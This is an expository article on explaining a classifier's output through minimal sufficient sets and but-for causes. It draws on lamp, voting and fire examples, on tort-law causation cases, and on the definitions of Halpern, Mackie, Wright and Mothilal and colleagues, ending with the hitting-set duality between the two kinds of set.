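# Minimal sufficient causes and but-for causes as explanations of a classifier's output

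## Two tests for a cause: enough for the output, or needed for it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank might use one to label loan applications "approve" or "refuse". Someone who asks why an application was refused may want to know which facts in it were enough for a refusal, whatever else the file contained. Or they may want to know which facts, had they been different, would have led to an approval. Minimal sufficient sets answer the first question, and but-for causes answer the second.

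Philosophers and lawyers developed both tests long before classifiers existed, mostly using examples of house fires and shootings. The two tests can give different results for the same input, because a feature may be enough by itself for the label even though changing it would not change the label.

### A classifier as a causal model

A classifier with two labels is a function that takes a list of input features, x₁ to xₙ, and returns 0 or 1. A feature might be the brightness of a pixel or an applicant's income. The same feature values always give the same label.

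A function alone does not define what it means to change one feature and leave the others as they are. If the applicant's income had been higher, for example, the savings might have been higher too. Defining such a change requires a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a model from earlier work by Mothilal and colleagues. Its variables are the pixels and one output. Factors outside the model determine the pixels, and the neural network computes the output from them. No pixel influences another, and every combination of pixel values can occur. Chockler and Halpern suspect that pixels in real images are causally connected, so this independence is a simplification.

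A *context* is one complete assignment of values to the inputs, such as one image or one filled-in application. An *intervention* sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves the equations of all other variables unchanged. In the flat model, repainting some pixels therefore doesn't change the rest of the image. *Masking* is an intervention that replaces a pixel with a fixed value, such as black, to represent its absence. Each pixel is then either shown or covered, so an image of n pixels gives 2ⁿ contexts. Chockler and Halpern note that most existing tools for explaining image classifiers fit their definition if the only contexts are the original image and all its partial coverings.

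### A lamp with two switches

A pixel that is either shown or covered behaves like a switch, so a lamp with two switches, A and B, can illustrate the difference between the tests. The lamp lights only when both switches are on if they are wired in series, but one is enough if they are wired in parallel. When both switches are on, the lamp is lit under either wiring, and we can use each test to explain why.

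When switches A and B are wired in series and both are on, turning either one off puts the lamp out. A *but-for cause* is a single input value that, if changed alone, would change the output, so each switch being on is a but-for cause of the light. Neither is enough by itself, because the lamp stays lit only while both switches are on.

If the switches are wired in parallel instead, switch A alone is enough to keep the lamp lit, whatever happens to B, and the same is true of B. Neither switch is a but-for cause, because the lamp goes out only if both are turned off.

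The general definitions need sets. A *minimal but-for set* is a set of inputs that one can change together so as to change the output, while no smaller part of the set can do so. A *minimal sufficient set* is a set of input values that secures the output whatever the other inputs do, within the stated contexts, while no smaller part of it does. In symbols, let x be the actual context and S a set of inputs:

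- S is sufficient if f(y) = f(x) for every context y that agrees with x on S.
- S is a but-for set if f(y) ≠ f(x) for at least one context y that agrees with x everywhere outside S.

A but-for cause is then a but-for set with one member. Sufficiency requires the output to stay the same under every setting of the inputs outside S, whereas the but-for test requires only one resetting of the inputs inside S that changes the output. The sets for the lamp's four contexts under each wiring are as follows.

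| Wiring | A | B | Lamp | Minimal but-for sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | on | on | lit | {A}; {B} | {A, B} |
| Series | on | off | dark | {B} | {B} |
| Series | off | on | dark | {A} | {A} |
| Series | off | off | dark | {A, B} | {A}; {B} |
| Parallel | on | on | lit | {A, B} | {A}; {B} |
| Parallel | on | off | lit | {A} | {A} |
| Parallel | off | on | lit | {B} | {B} |
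| Parallel | off | off | dark | {A}; {B} | {A, B} |

The two tests agree when the switches are in different positions and disagree when they are in the same position. In *overdetermination*, more inputs favour the outcome than it needs. This happens when the parallel lamp is lit with both switches on and when the series lamp is dark with both switches off. In every row, each minimal but-for set shares at least one switch with each minimal sufficient set, and the same is true of inputs for classifiers in general.

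A set is minimal if no part of it would do the same job alone, so a minimal set need not be the smallest one. Suppose a third switch, C, is wired in parallel with the series pair A and B, so that the lamp lights when C is on or when A and B both are. With all three on, the minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}. The pair is minimal despite being larger, because neither A nor B is sufficient without the other. The minimal but-for sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, and again no single switch is a but-for cause. Without the minimality requirement, both notions would explain very little, because every irrelevant feature would appear in some explanation. The complete set of features is always sufficient, and it is also a but-for set for any classifier that does not give every input the same label.

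Testing for sufficiency can also take far more work. With n two-valued inputs, flipping one input shows whether it is a but-for cause, but confirming that a set of k inputs is sufficient may require trying all 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings of the rest. For 5 switches out of 20, that is 32,768 settings, and for a photograph there are far too many to try. Chockler and Halpern say that existing tools first rank the pixels and then build an approximate explanation from the highest-ranked ones because exact computation is intractable.

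Two notions from the technical literature fit into this scheme. An *actual cause*, in the definition of Halpern's that Chockler and Halpern use, is a minimal set whose change would alter the outcome, where one may hold some other variables at their actual values while making the change. In the flat model this permission adds nothing, as the other inputs keep their values anyway, and actual causes are simply minimal but-for sets. Chockler and Halpern also define a "sufficient cause", which is a minimal sufficient set with one more requirement: at least one of its members must belong to an actual cause. They prove that the requirement takes care of itself when the inputs are independent, all their combinations can occur, the output depends on nothing else, and some setting of the inputs would change it. The reasoning is short. If a set secures the output, then any change that alters the output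 has to touch that set, and a minimal change of this kind is an actual cause with a member in it. (Halpern's full definition of an explanation builds on sufficient causes and adds a choice of contexts.)

### Two fires, and what the law made of them

In 1748, David Hume treated the two tests as one. He defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then added, as if restating this, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, a survey of the concept in law and philosophy, point out that the first definition makes a cause sufficient for its effect, while the second makes it necessary. John Stuart Mill saw in 1843 that one kind of effect can have several sets of conditions, each just enough to produce it, but he assumed that only one such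 set would be complete in any particular case. When only one set is complete, the two tests agree about every condition, because each member of that set is also a but-for cause.

Courts mostly use the necessity test, under which a defendant's act caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred but for the act. In the usual counterexample, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned down even if one of the fires had been absent, so neither was a cause by the but-for test. The same is true of the parallel lamp with both switches on, since turning off either switch alone would leave it lit.

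The example is often linked to a real case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920). Jacob Anderson said that a railway's engine had set a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918, and that it smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. Great fires were sweeping through north-eastern Minnesota that day, and the railway argued that it owed nothing if other fires, for which nobody was responsible, would have done the damage anyway. The Supreme Court of Minnesota declined to adopt that rule. It upheld a verdict for Anderson from a jury that had been told to consider whether the railway's fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. But the court also said it was doubtful whether the evidence raised the question, and Wright and Puppe list *Anderson* among the cases that American lawyers wrongly cite as examples of two independently sufficient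 causes. So although the decision is good evidence of how that court would have treated two sufficient fires, it is weak evidence that two such fires reached Anderson's land.

Courts still treat this situation as an exception to the but-for test, which they otherwise keep. According to the Massachusetts Bar Association (2021), the state's highest court dropped the "substantial factor" test for most cases in *Doull v. Foster* because it found the test unnecessarily confusing. But the court wanted jurors to be told that they need not apply the but-for test where, for example, two fires converge on one building.

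Some writers defend the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is "destruction by two merged fires", then each fire was needed for it. Wright and Puppe object that one could prove anything a cause in this way, even the hat the victim was wearing, by including it in the description of the injury. The same redescription is possible with classifiers, because many of them compute a score and then turn it into a label, and far more inputs are but-for causes of the exact score than of the label. But someone who asks why the label was "refuse" is asking about the label, so explaining the exact score would answer a different question.

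Another repair is to bundle the fires and count the pair as the cause, since removing one fire would not have prevented the damage but removing both would have. In the terms of the lamp example, the pair is a but-for set. Wright and Puppe object that such bundles can include irrelevant conditions, because removing both fires and a passing cyclist would also have prevented the damage. Requiring the set to be minimal excludes the cyclist, but it does not answer their other objection, that the bundle is the same whether the fires merged or one arrived after the other had burned the house down. Distinguishing those cases requires a model with intermediate steps between the fires and the damage, which a flat model of inputs and output lacks.

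### INUS conditions and the NESS test

The philosopher J. L. Mackie explained causes in terms of sufficient conditions. In the main example of *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965), experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight, and it was not sufficient, since there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby. Mackie suggests the experts mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a larger condition (short-circuit, inflammable material, no sprinkler in the right spot) that was enough for the fire, though other conditions would also have been enough. He called such a part an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". He called the larger condition, which has no redundant parts,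 a minimal sufficient condition, a phrase he borrowed from Konrad Marc-Wogau.

Mackie writes the complete list of ways to get the effect as "AX or Y", where A is the INUS condition, X is whatever must accompany it, and Y stands for all the other minimal sufficient conditions. The three-switch lamp has this form ("A and B, or C"), so A is an INUS condition of the light. In the two-switch lamps, A is only what Mackie calls "at least" an INUS condition, because the series wiring has no Y and the parallel wiring has no X.

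Mackie did not offer INUS as a solution to the two fires. On his account, saying that A caused the effect usually also implies that no other complete sufficient condition was present, apart from any that contain A. He considers a barn struck by lightning just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into the straw, and a man shot through the heart by two bullets from a firing squad at the same moment. Neither bullet meets his requirements. Mackie finds this acceptable because people hesitate to call either bullet the cause of death, but he leaves everyone free to adopt a rule by which each of them was.

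A cricket example shows why he makes an exception for conditions that contain A. A team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured, so he cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury clearly caused the defeat because it belongs to both of the conditions that were enough for losing. The simplest link between the two tests is that a single input is a but-for cause when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set in the actual context.

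The lawyers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already gone further in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They counted a condition as causally relevant if it was necessary to complete some set of conditions that were jointly sufficient for the result. Wright and Puppe complain that both philosophers and lawyers credit this idea to Mackie, who knew the book and in any case kept to the but-for test for particular events. *Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) revived the idea and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the house example, the first fire, oxygen, fuel, a suitable wind and a house to burn form a sufficient set without the second fire. The set is no longer sufficient if the first fire is removed, so the first fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, the second fire was also a cause.

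Some critics object that this amounts to pretending the other fire did not exist. Wright and Puppe answer that leaving a condition off the list does not mean assuming it was absent, and that one must still check that it did not prevent any listed condition from being in place. For a classifier, the definition of sufficiency includes that check, because a sufficient set must guarantee the label under every setting of the remaining inputs. An input passes the NESS test if and only if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the parallel lamp with both switches on, A and B both pass, although neither is a but-for cause.

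Sufficiency is easier to establish for classifiers than for house fires. Hardly anything in the world is strictly sufficient for anything else, since, as Mackie mentions, a nuclear explosion could destroy the earth just after the short-circuit. He therefore fixes a "causal field", a range of cases, and looks for what distinguishes the cases in the field where the effect occurs from those where it does not. If the field is one man's life, exposure to radiation can explain why he has skin cancer now and did not have it earlier. If the field is all men who were exposed, it cannot explain why he has cancer and others do not. For a classifier, the stated contexts serve as the causal field. If somebody tapes switch B of the series lamp in the "on" position, and we count only contexts in which B is on, then {A} is sufficient for the light, where before it took {A, B}. Because a classifier's inputs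 form a finite list, stating the contexts determines which sets are sufficient, though finding them may take a long time.

### The same words for opposite things

The term "sufficient cause" has nearly opposite meanings in Miller (2018), *Contrastive Explanation*, and in Chockler and Halpern, though both papers work with versions of Halpern's definitions. Miller calls a set of conditions a "sufficient cause" if changing some of their values would make the event not occur, and an "actual cause" if the set is also minimal. His sufficient cause is therefore a but-for set. For the parallel lamp with both switches on, Miller's definition gives only one sufficient cause of the light, the pair {A, B}, while Chockler and Halpern's gives two, {A} and {B}.

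Miller describes a toy classifier for arthropods that returns "bee" for an animal with six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings, and "unknown" for any combination of features missing from its table. He correctly works out that having six legs is an actual cause of the label "bee", since the label would change with any other number of legs. By his definitions, having six legs is therefore also a sufficient cause. But it is not enough for "bee", because beetles and flies in the same table have six legs too, and only all five features together guarantee the label.

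| Term | Used by | Meaning for a classifier with independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| sufficient cause | Chockler and Halpern | minimal sufficient set |
| sufficient cause | Miller | but-for set, minimal or not |
| actual cause | Chockler and Halpern; Miller | minimal but-for set |
| minimal sufficient condition | Mackie | minimal sufficient set |
| strongly necessary condition | Wright and Puppe | but-for cause |
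| NESS condition | Wright | member of at least one minimal sufficient set |

"Contrastive" also has two uses. For Miller, a contrastive explanation answers "why P rather than Q?" by pairing a cause of P with the corresponding cause that Q would have had. Researchers who derive explanations of classifiers by formal logic use "contrastive explanation" for a minimal but-for set over all possible inputs, and "abductive explanation" for a minimal sufficient set over all possible inputs.

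## One vote is enough, or one lit pixel

With a third switch, the parallel lamp becomes the example that Chockler and Halpern use to compare two definitions of explanation. Three voters, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain. They decide independently, and a single vote elects the candidate. The same rule describes a tiny image classifier that returns the label 1 if at least one of three pixels is lit, and 0 if all three are dark. If 1 stands for a vote or a lit pixel and 0 for an abstention or a dark one, the outcome O is the largest of the three values:

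O = max(A, B, C)

Three digits identify each context. In 101, for example, A and C vote and B abstains. The candidate wins in all eight contexts except 000.

| Votes (A, B, C) | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal but-for sets |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | {A}; {B}; {C} | {A, B, C} |
| 101 | {A}; {C} | {A, C} |
| 100 | {A} | {A} |

In 111, A's vote is enough because the candidate wins in all four contexts that contain it (111, 110, 101 and 100). But if A alone had abstained, B and C would still have elected the candidate, so A's vote is not a but-for cause, and neither is B's or C's. Even if two of them had abstained, the third vote would have been enough, so the only minimal but-for set is all three votes. This set shrinks when there are fewer votes, and in 100 A's vote is both sufficient and a but-for cause. B's abstention in 101 appears in neither column, since it does nothing to secure a win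 and reversing it would only add a vote. The pattern is reversed in 000, where it takes all three abstentions to secure the defeat and each of them is a but-for cause of it.

Someone who asks why the candidate won in 111 might accept A's vote as an answer, or might want all three votes. The two definitions differ on which answer is an explanation.

### Is A's vote an actual cause?

Both definitions rely on the notion of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern use the version from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. In its notation, M is the causal model, u is the context and φ is the outcome. X stands for one or more variables and x for their values. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in context u, and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true there if one set X to x′. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

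- **AC1.** Both the cause and the outcome occurred: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** Some change to X would undo the outcome, possibly while other variables stay at their actual values. That is, there are values x′ for X and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets AC2.

In 111, A = 1 meets AC1 because A voted and the candidate won. It fails AC2 because, if A abstains, the candidate still wins with the votes of B and C, even when those votes are held fixed at their actual value of 1. Any two votes fail AC2 in the same way. All three together meet AC2, since the candidate loses if everyone abstains, and they meet AC3 because any smaller group leaves a vote in place. The only actual cause of the win is therefore A = 1 ∧ B = 1 ∧ C = 1, where ∧ means "and". Halpern calls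 each single vote "part of a cause".

It may seem odd to say that A's vote was not a cause, and under Halpern's two earlier definitions, written with Judea Pearl, it was one. Halpern compares all three definitions on a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough to start the fire. Under the earlier definitions each event is a cause, while under the 2015 definition only the pair is. He sees merit in both results. Calling each event a cause is natural, but the newer definition can distinguish this fire from one that needed both lightning and a match.

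A more detailed model can also turn part of a cause into a cause. Halpern adds three variables to the forest model, for a fire from lightning only, from the match only, and from both. When both occur, the "lightning only" and "match only" variables are 0. If we hold these two at 0 and remove the lightning, nothing in the model starts the fire, so the lightning meets AC2 by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes such variables cares how the fire started. The flat model of the election has no variables between the votes and the outcome, so A's vote remains only part of a cause.

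### From sufficient cause to explanation

Halpern's sufficient cause combines a guarantee of the outcome with a link to an actual cause. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets four conditions:

- **SC1.** Both X = x and φ are true in (M, u), as in AC1.
- **SC2.** At least one member of X = x belongs to an actual cause. That is, for some member X₁ = x₁ there is a (possibly empty) list Y = y such that X₁ = x₁ ∧ Y = y is an actual cause of φ in (M, u).
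- **SC3.** Setting X to x gives the outcome everywhere: (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′.
- **SC4.** No smaller part of X = x meets SC1 to SC3.

In 111, A = 1 meets all four conditions. It meets SC2 with Y = y as B = 1 ∧ C = 1, which together with A's vote makes up the actual cause. It meets SC3 because the candidate wins in all eight contexts if A is made to vote, including 000, where the candidate would otherwise lose. It meets SC4 because its only smaller part is the empty set, which does not prevent that loss. The votes of A and B together meet SC1 to SC3 but fail SC4, because either vote alone is sufficient.

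SC2 allows the actual cause to contain votes that are not in the sufficient cause. In this example, SC2 follows from the other conditions because the voters decide independently.

SC3 depends heavily on which contexts are listed. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, calls this kind of guarantee "weak sufficiency", meaning that setting X secures the outcome in each context when every other variable behaves as it would there. "Direct sufficiency" requires X to secure the outcome whatever values one forces on the other variables. The two notions agree in the voting example because its eight contexts contain every combination of votes. Beckers shows that many causal notions become indistinguishable when inputs are independent.

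The two kinds of sufficiency give different results in an example that Chockler and Halpern use to illustrate the definition. It has three arsonists and three contexts:

| Context | Matches needed to burn the forest | Arsonists who drop one |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| u₂ | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| u₃ | 2 | 1 and 3 |

Chockler and Halpern call the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together a sufficient cause of the fire in u₁ and u₂. They check SC1 to SC3 but not SC4, the minimality condition, which the pair fails if these are the only contexts. Arsonist 1's match meets SC3 alone, because arsonist 3 supplies the second match in u₃. The pair is minimal under direct sufficiency, because one could stop arsonist 3. Adding contexts where arsonist 3 stays home and two matches are still needed would also fix the example.

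An explanation, in Halpern's sense, is relative to a set K of contexts. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe K as the contexts that an agent considers possible. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if it meets these conditions:

- **EX1(a).** In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, some member of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ. This is SC2 applied across K.
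- **EX1(b).** (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′ in K. This is SC3 restricted to K.
- **EX2.** No smaller part of X = x meets EX1(a) and EX1(b).
- **EX3.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ for at least one context u in K.

Let K contain all eight voting contexts, and let the candidate explanation be A = 1. A votes in four of them, and the actual causes of the win are as follows:

- in 111, the votes of A, B and C
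- in 110, the votes of A and B
- in 101, the votes of A and C
- in 100, the vote of A

A's vote belongs to each of these causes, so it meets EX1(a). It meets EX1(b) because making A vote gives a win in all eight contexts. EX2 holds because the empty set does not give a win in all eight, and any of the four listed contexts satisfies EX3. A's vote alone is therefore an explanation of the win, as are B's and C's. In 111, the only actual cause is the three votes together, so no single vote is an actual cause there. The three votes together are not an explanation, because EX2 excludes any list when part of it would be enough.

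Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, finds the same reversal in the forest fire example. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the two together are the cause, but each alone is an explanation. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, each alone is a cause, but only the two together are an explanation.

An explanation can be shorter when the person asking already knows some of the facts. Suppose someone knows that lightning struck the wet forest but not whether anybody dropped a match. K then has two contexts, both with lightning, and the match alone is an explanation. Halpern calls this explanation trivial because anyone who sees the fire can infer the match. For an explanation to be nontrivial, his optional condition EX4 requires K to contain a context in which the outcome occurs without X = x. A's vote meets this condition because the candidate also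 wins in 011.

EX1(a) lets the actual cause extend beyond the explanation because of a tension that Halpern and Pass describe between the two halves of EX1. An explanation may need extra members to guarantee the outcome in every context, even if causation doesn't require those members in every context. A cause may also need members that the explanation doesn't. In their example, two people, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Only the two throws together are an actual cause of its shattering, but either throw guarantees it, and each is an explanation.

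### Must the explanation contain the whole cause?

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives the rival definition, as part of an attempt to bring two families of explanation tools under one account. Its "ideal model explanation" must also guarantee the output in all contexts, be minimal, and occur together with the output in at least one context. But its necessity condition requires that, in each context where the explanation and the output both occur, some subset of the explanation is itself an actual cause. Halpern's EX1(a) requires only that the explanation and a cause overlap.

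With Halpern's notion of actual cause, A = 1 fails this condition because the only actual cause in 111 is all three votes together. Adding B = 1 still leaves out C's vote, which is part of that cause. The same argument applies to any omitted voter, so Chockler and Halpern conclude that A = 1 ∧ B = 1 ∧ C = 1 is the only explanation under this definition. They reject this result as contrary to intuition, because A's vote would have elected the candidate in any context.

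Their conclusion is right for 111, but they do not mention a stranger consequence of the definition. Suppose that only A and C vote (101). The explanation must again mention all three people, so it becomes "A voted, B abstained and C voted". This meets every condition, because the actual cause in 101, the votes of A and C, lies inside it, and dropping any item brings back contexts where the cause lies partly outside. The explanation therefore includes B's abstention, which contributed nothing to the victory.

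Chockler and Halpern also describe a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". A tool might find three explanations of the label: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. They consider each one an acceptable explanation by itself, but say that under Mothilal and colleagues' account only all three together would count. The photograph is imaginary, but Chockler and Halpern cite an earlier observation that images usually have more than one explanation.

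The cat example matches the election exactly only if each pair of body parts is either wholly visible or wholly covered. If the six parts can be covered separately, and the classifier returns "cat" whenever at least one complete pair is visible, then covering one part from each pair is enough to remove the label. The ears, nose, tail and fur would meet the necessity condition, because the ears and nose secure the label and covering the ears, tail and fur removes it. All six parts together would therefore fail minimality. Chockler and Halpern thus overstate how much of the cat the rival definition requires, but their objection still holds, because the ears and nose are enough for the label yet do not qualify as an explanation without a part from each of the other pairs.

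### A looser notion of cause

This objection assumes Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which differs from the one Mothilal and colleagues give. Their version of AC2 lets one set the other features W to any values w′, including values they did not have in the actual context. X = a then counts as a cause of the output if, with W set to w′, the output occurs when X = a but not when X has some other value a′.

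Under that definition, A's vote is a cause in 111 because, if B and C abstain, the candidate wins exactly when A votes. The same change works in 110, 101 and 100, so A = 1 meets the necessity condition in every context where A votes. It also guarantees the win and is minimal, so A's vote alone is an ideal explanation. The list of all three votes is not an ideal explanation because it is no longer minimal. The definition as printed therefore does not produce the result that Chockler and Halpern object to.

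The same is true of any classifier with independent inputs whose output is not constant. If we remove any member s from a minimal sufficient set S, the remaining set is not sufficient, so some context agrees with the rest of S but has a different output. Suppose we give all the inputs outside S their values from that context. The output is still the original one if s keeps its original value, because S is sufficient, but it changes if s takes its value from the other context. So s alone meets the looser test, and the necessity condition adds nothing to sufficiency and minimality. When every combination of inputs is possible, the ideal explanations are exactly the minimal sufficient sets, which are also Halpern's explanations.

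Chockler and Halpern noticed that this definition does not require the other features to keep their actual values, and wrote that this "appears to be an oversight". Mothilal and colleagues may instead have chosen an older version. They label the definition "original", and the first Halpern-Pearl definition, from 2001, did allow such changes. The 2001 definition also had a further safeguard, but this has no effect in a flat model.

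The older definition, from 2001, has a known counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, which Halpern retells. A prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun alone. A loads the first gun, B doesn't fire it, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The three-switch lamp ("A and B, or C") has the same structure when A is on, B is off and C is on, so that only C is keeping the lamp lit. AC2 requires B and C to stay as they were, so A is not a cause. The looser definition avoids the odd result in the election, but it also counts inputs as causes when they played no part in producing the actual output.

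In practice, Mothilal and colleagues do not rely on it. When they connect their account to tools that search for changed inputs with a different output, they count only but-for causes. To measure whether a set of features was necessary, they let such a tool change only those features and record how often it finds a different output. They apply this measure, which amounts to the but-for test, to income and credit data. On that reading the objection holds, because changing A's vote in 111 does not change the result.

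The measure is a matter of degree, however. Mothilal and colleagues consider the ideal definition impractical for most real models, so they replace "every context" with a share of contexts. They call the share that passes the causal test alpha and the share that passes the sufficiency test beta. If all eight voting contexts are equally likely, beta is 1 for any list containing at least one vote for the candidate. Alpha depends on whose causal test one uses:

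| Candidate explanation | Contexts that contain these votes | Alpha if changing only these votes must change the result | Alpha if one of these votes must belong to an actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| A = 1 ∧ B = 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A = 1 ∧ B = 1 ∧ C = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the but-for measure, A's vote is no longer ruled out, but it scores only a quarter of what the three votes score together. Under Halpern's condition, it has the highest possible score, and adding votes only makes the explanation unnecessarily long.

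Some of the disagreement comes from the word "cause". In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) count part of a cause as a cause, a convention they credit to Halpern. By that convention, A's vote in 111 is a cause after all, and it would satisfy the necessity condition of Mothilal and colleagues without changing B's or C's vote.

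A definition of explanation for images can omit the causal condition. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that yields the original label when those pixels keep their original values and other data replace the rest of the image. If all three pixels of the small image are lit and the replacement is black, each pixel alone is an explanation of the label 1.

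## Majority votes at different margins

When the winning side needs several votes, rather than just one as in the three-voter election, the size of the majority affects how much the two tests differ. Suppose 11 people vote on a motion, which passes if the number of supporters, k, is at least the quota, q = 6. The same rule describes a classifier that outputs 1 if at least 6 pixels in a row of 11 are lit.

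A set of votes was enough to pass the motion if the motion would still have passed with everyone outside the set voting against it. This requires at least q supporters in the set. Opponents in the set don't help, so each minimal sufficient set consists of exactly q supporters.

A set of supporters is a but-for set if the motion would have failed had they all switched sides. The motion fails if fewer than q supporters remain, which takes at least k − q + 1 switches, so each minimal but-for set contains exactly k − q + 1 supporters.

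| Result | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal but-for sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 set of six | 6 sets of one |
| 7–4 | 7 sets of six | 21 sets of two |
| 8–3 | 28 sets of six | 56 sets of three |
| 9–2 | 84 sets of six | 126 sets of four |
| 10–1 | 210 sets of six | 252 sets of five |
| 11–0 | 462 sets of six | 462 sets of six |

At 6–5, each supporter's vote is a but-for cause of the result, but only all six votes together are sufficient for it. At 8–3, no single vote is a but-for cause, because three supporters would have to switch to defeat the motion. Any six of the eight votes are still sufficient to pass it. A wider margin therefore increases the size of a minimal but-for set, but a minimal sufficient set stays the size of the quota.

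At 11–0 the two collections are identical, since any six votes were enough to pass the motion and any six switches would have defeated it. With k votes in favour and a quota of q, each minimal sufficient set has q members and each but-for set has k − q + 1, so the sizes match only when k = 2q − 1, which is 11 for a quota of 6. If the quota were 4, they would match at 7–4, and at 11–0 the sufficient sets would have four members and the but-for sets eight. If the quota were 8, they would never match, because a match would require 15 votes in favour and there are only 11 voters.

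Defeats follow the same pattern, with votes against the motion in place of votes for it. With n voters, it takes n − q + 1 votes to block a motion, which is again 6 here.

### How each collection determines the other

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal but-for sets, and vice versa. In an 8–3 vote, for example, any six supporters leave out only two of the eight, so they share at least one member with every set of three supporters. Any five supporters leave out three, and those three form a but-for set that shares no member with the five.

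Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, established this duality for classifiers over all possible inputs. Their proof is a few lines long because it relies on a theorem that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s, in work on diagnosing faulty systems. One can also prove it directly from the definitions:

1. A set S is sufficient exactly when the inputs outside S do not form a but-for set. If S is not sufficient, some context agrees with the actual one on S but has a different output. That context changes only inputs outside S, so those inputs form a but-for set. The same argument works backwards.
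2. A sufficient set stays sufficient if we add inputs to it. A but-for set also remains one, because the added inputs can keep their actual values.
3. A sufficient set S shares a member with every but-for set. If it shared none with some but-for set T, then T would lie entirely outside S. By step 2, all the inputs outside S would then form a but-for set, which contradicts step 1.
4. Conversely, a set S that shares a member with every but-for set is sufficient. Otherwise, by step 1, the inputs outside S would form a but-for set, and S has no member in common with that set.
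5. Every but-for set contains a minimal one, so it is enough to check the minimal ones. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the minimal but-for sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.
6. By step 1, a set is also a but-for set exactly when the inputs outside it are not sufficient. Steps 3 to 5 therefore still work if we exchange "sufficient" and "but-for" throughout.

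The proof works for any list of contexts, as long as both tests use the same list. The duality can fail if a program tests sufficiency just by masking all the other pixels at once, because this checks only one context.

Ignatiev and colleagues use logic to reach the same result. They combine a description of the input with the statement that the classifier gave it some other label, which produces a contradiction. A minimal group of feature values that keeps the contradiction is a minimal sufficient set, and a minimal group whose removal resolves it is a minimal but-for set. The researchers could therefore adapt existing programs for analysing contradictory formulas to list both kinds of explanation.

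The duality suggests a search that repeatedly picks a smallest set hitting every but-for set found so far and tests whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, some context keeps the set's values but changes the output, and the inputs that differ in that context contain a new but-for set. If it is sufficient, it is also minimal, because no smaller set hits even the but-for sets found so far.

One can also use the duality to check explanations, including one by Ignatiev and colleagues themselves. They borrow a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. The tree predicts "skips" if the book is long, and "reads" if it is short and starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "reads" if the author is known and "skips" otherwise. They conclude that, for a short book that starts a new thread and has a known author, "short" and "new thread" form the only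 minimal sufficient set for "reads".

The prediction "reads" has two minimal sufficient sets: "short" and "new thread", and "short" and "known author". The new thread is not a but-for cause, because if the thread changes to a follow-up, the tree still predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author. The minimal but-for sets are the length alone, and the thread and author together, since each includes at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set.

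The second set is easy to miss because the tree never checks the author of a short book that starts a new thread. In contrast, for a short follow-up by a known author, the tree checks length, thread and author, although length and author are enough. Marques-Silva (2022) warns in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that explanations from decision trees can contain arbitrarily many redundant conditions, even though many researchers consider these trees easy to interpret.

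### What the duality implies for single inputs

A single input is a but-for cause exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, because a one-member set can hit every set in a collection only if its member belongs to all of them. At 6–5, there is only one minimal sufficient set and every supporter belongs to it, so each is a but-for cause. At 8–3, each supporter belongs to 21 of the 28 sets, so none is a but-for cause. Likewise, a single input is sufficient alone exactly when it belongs to every minimal but-for set, as each vote did in the three-voter election.

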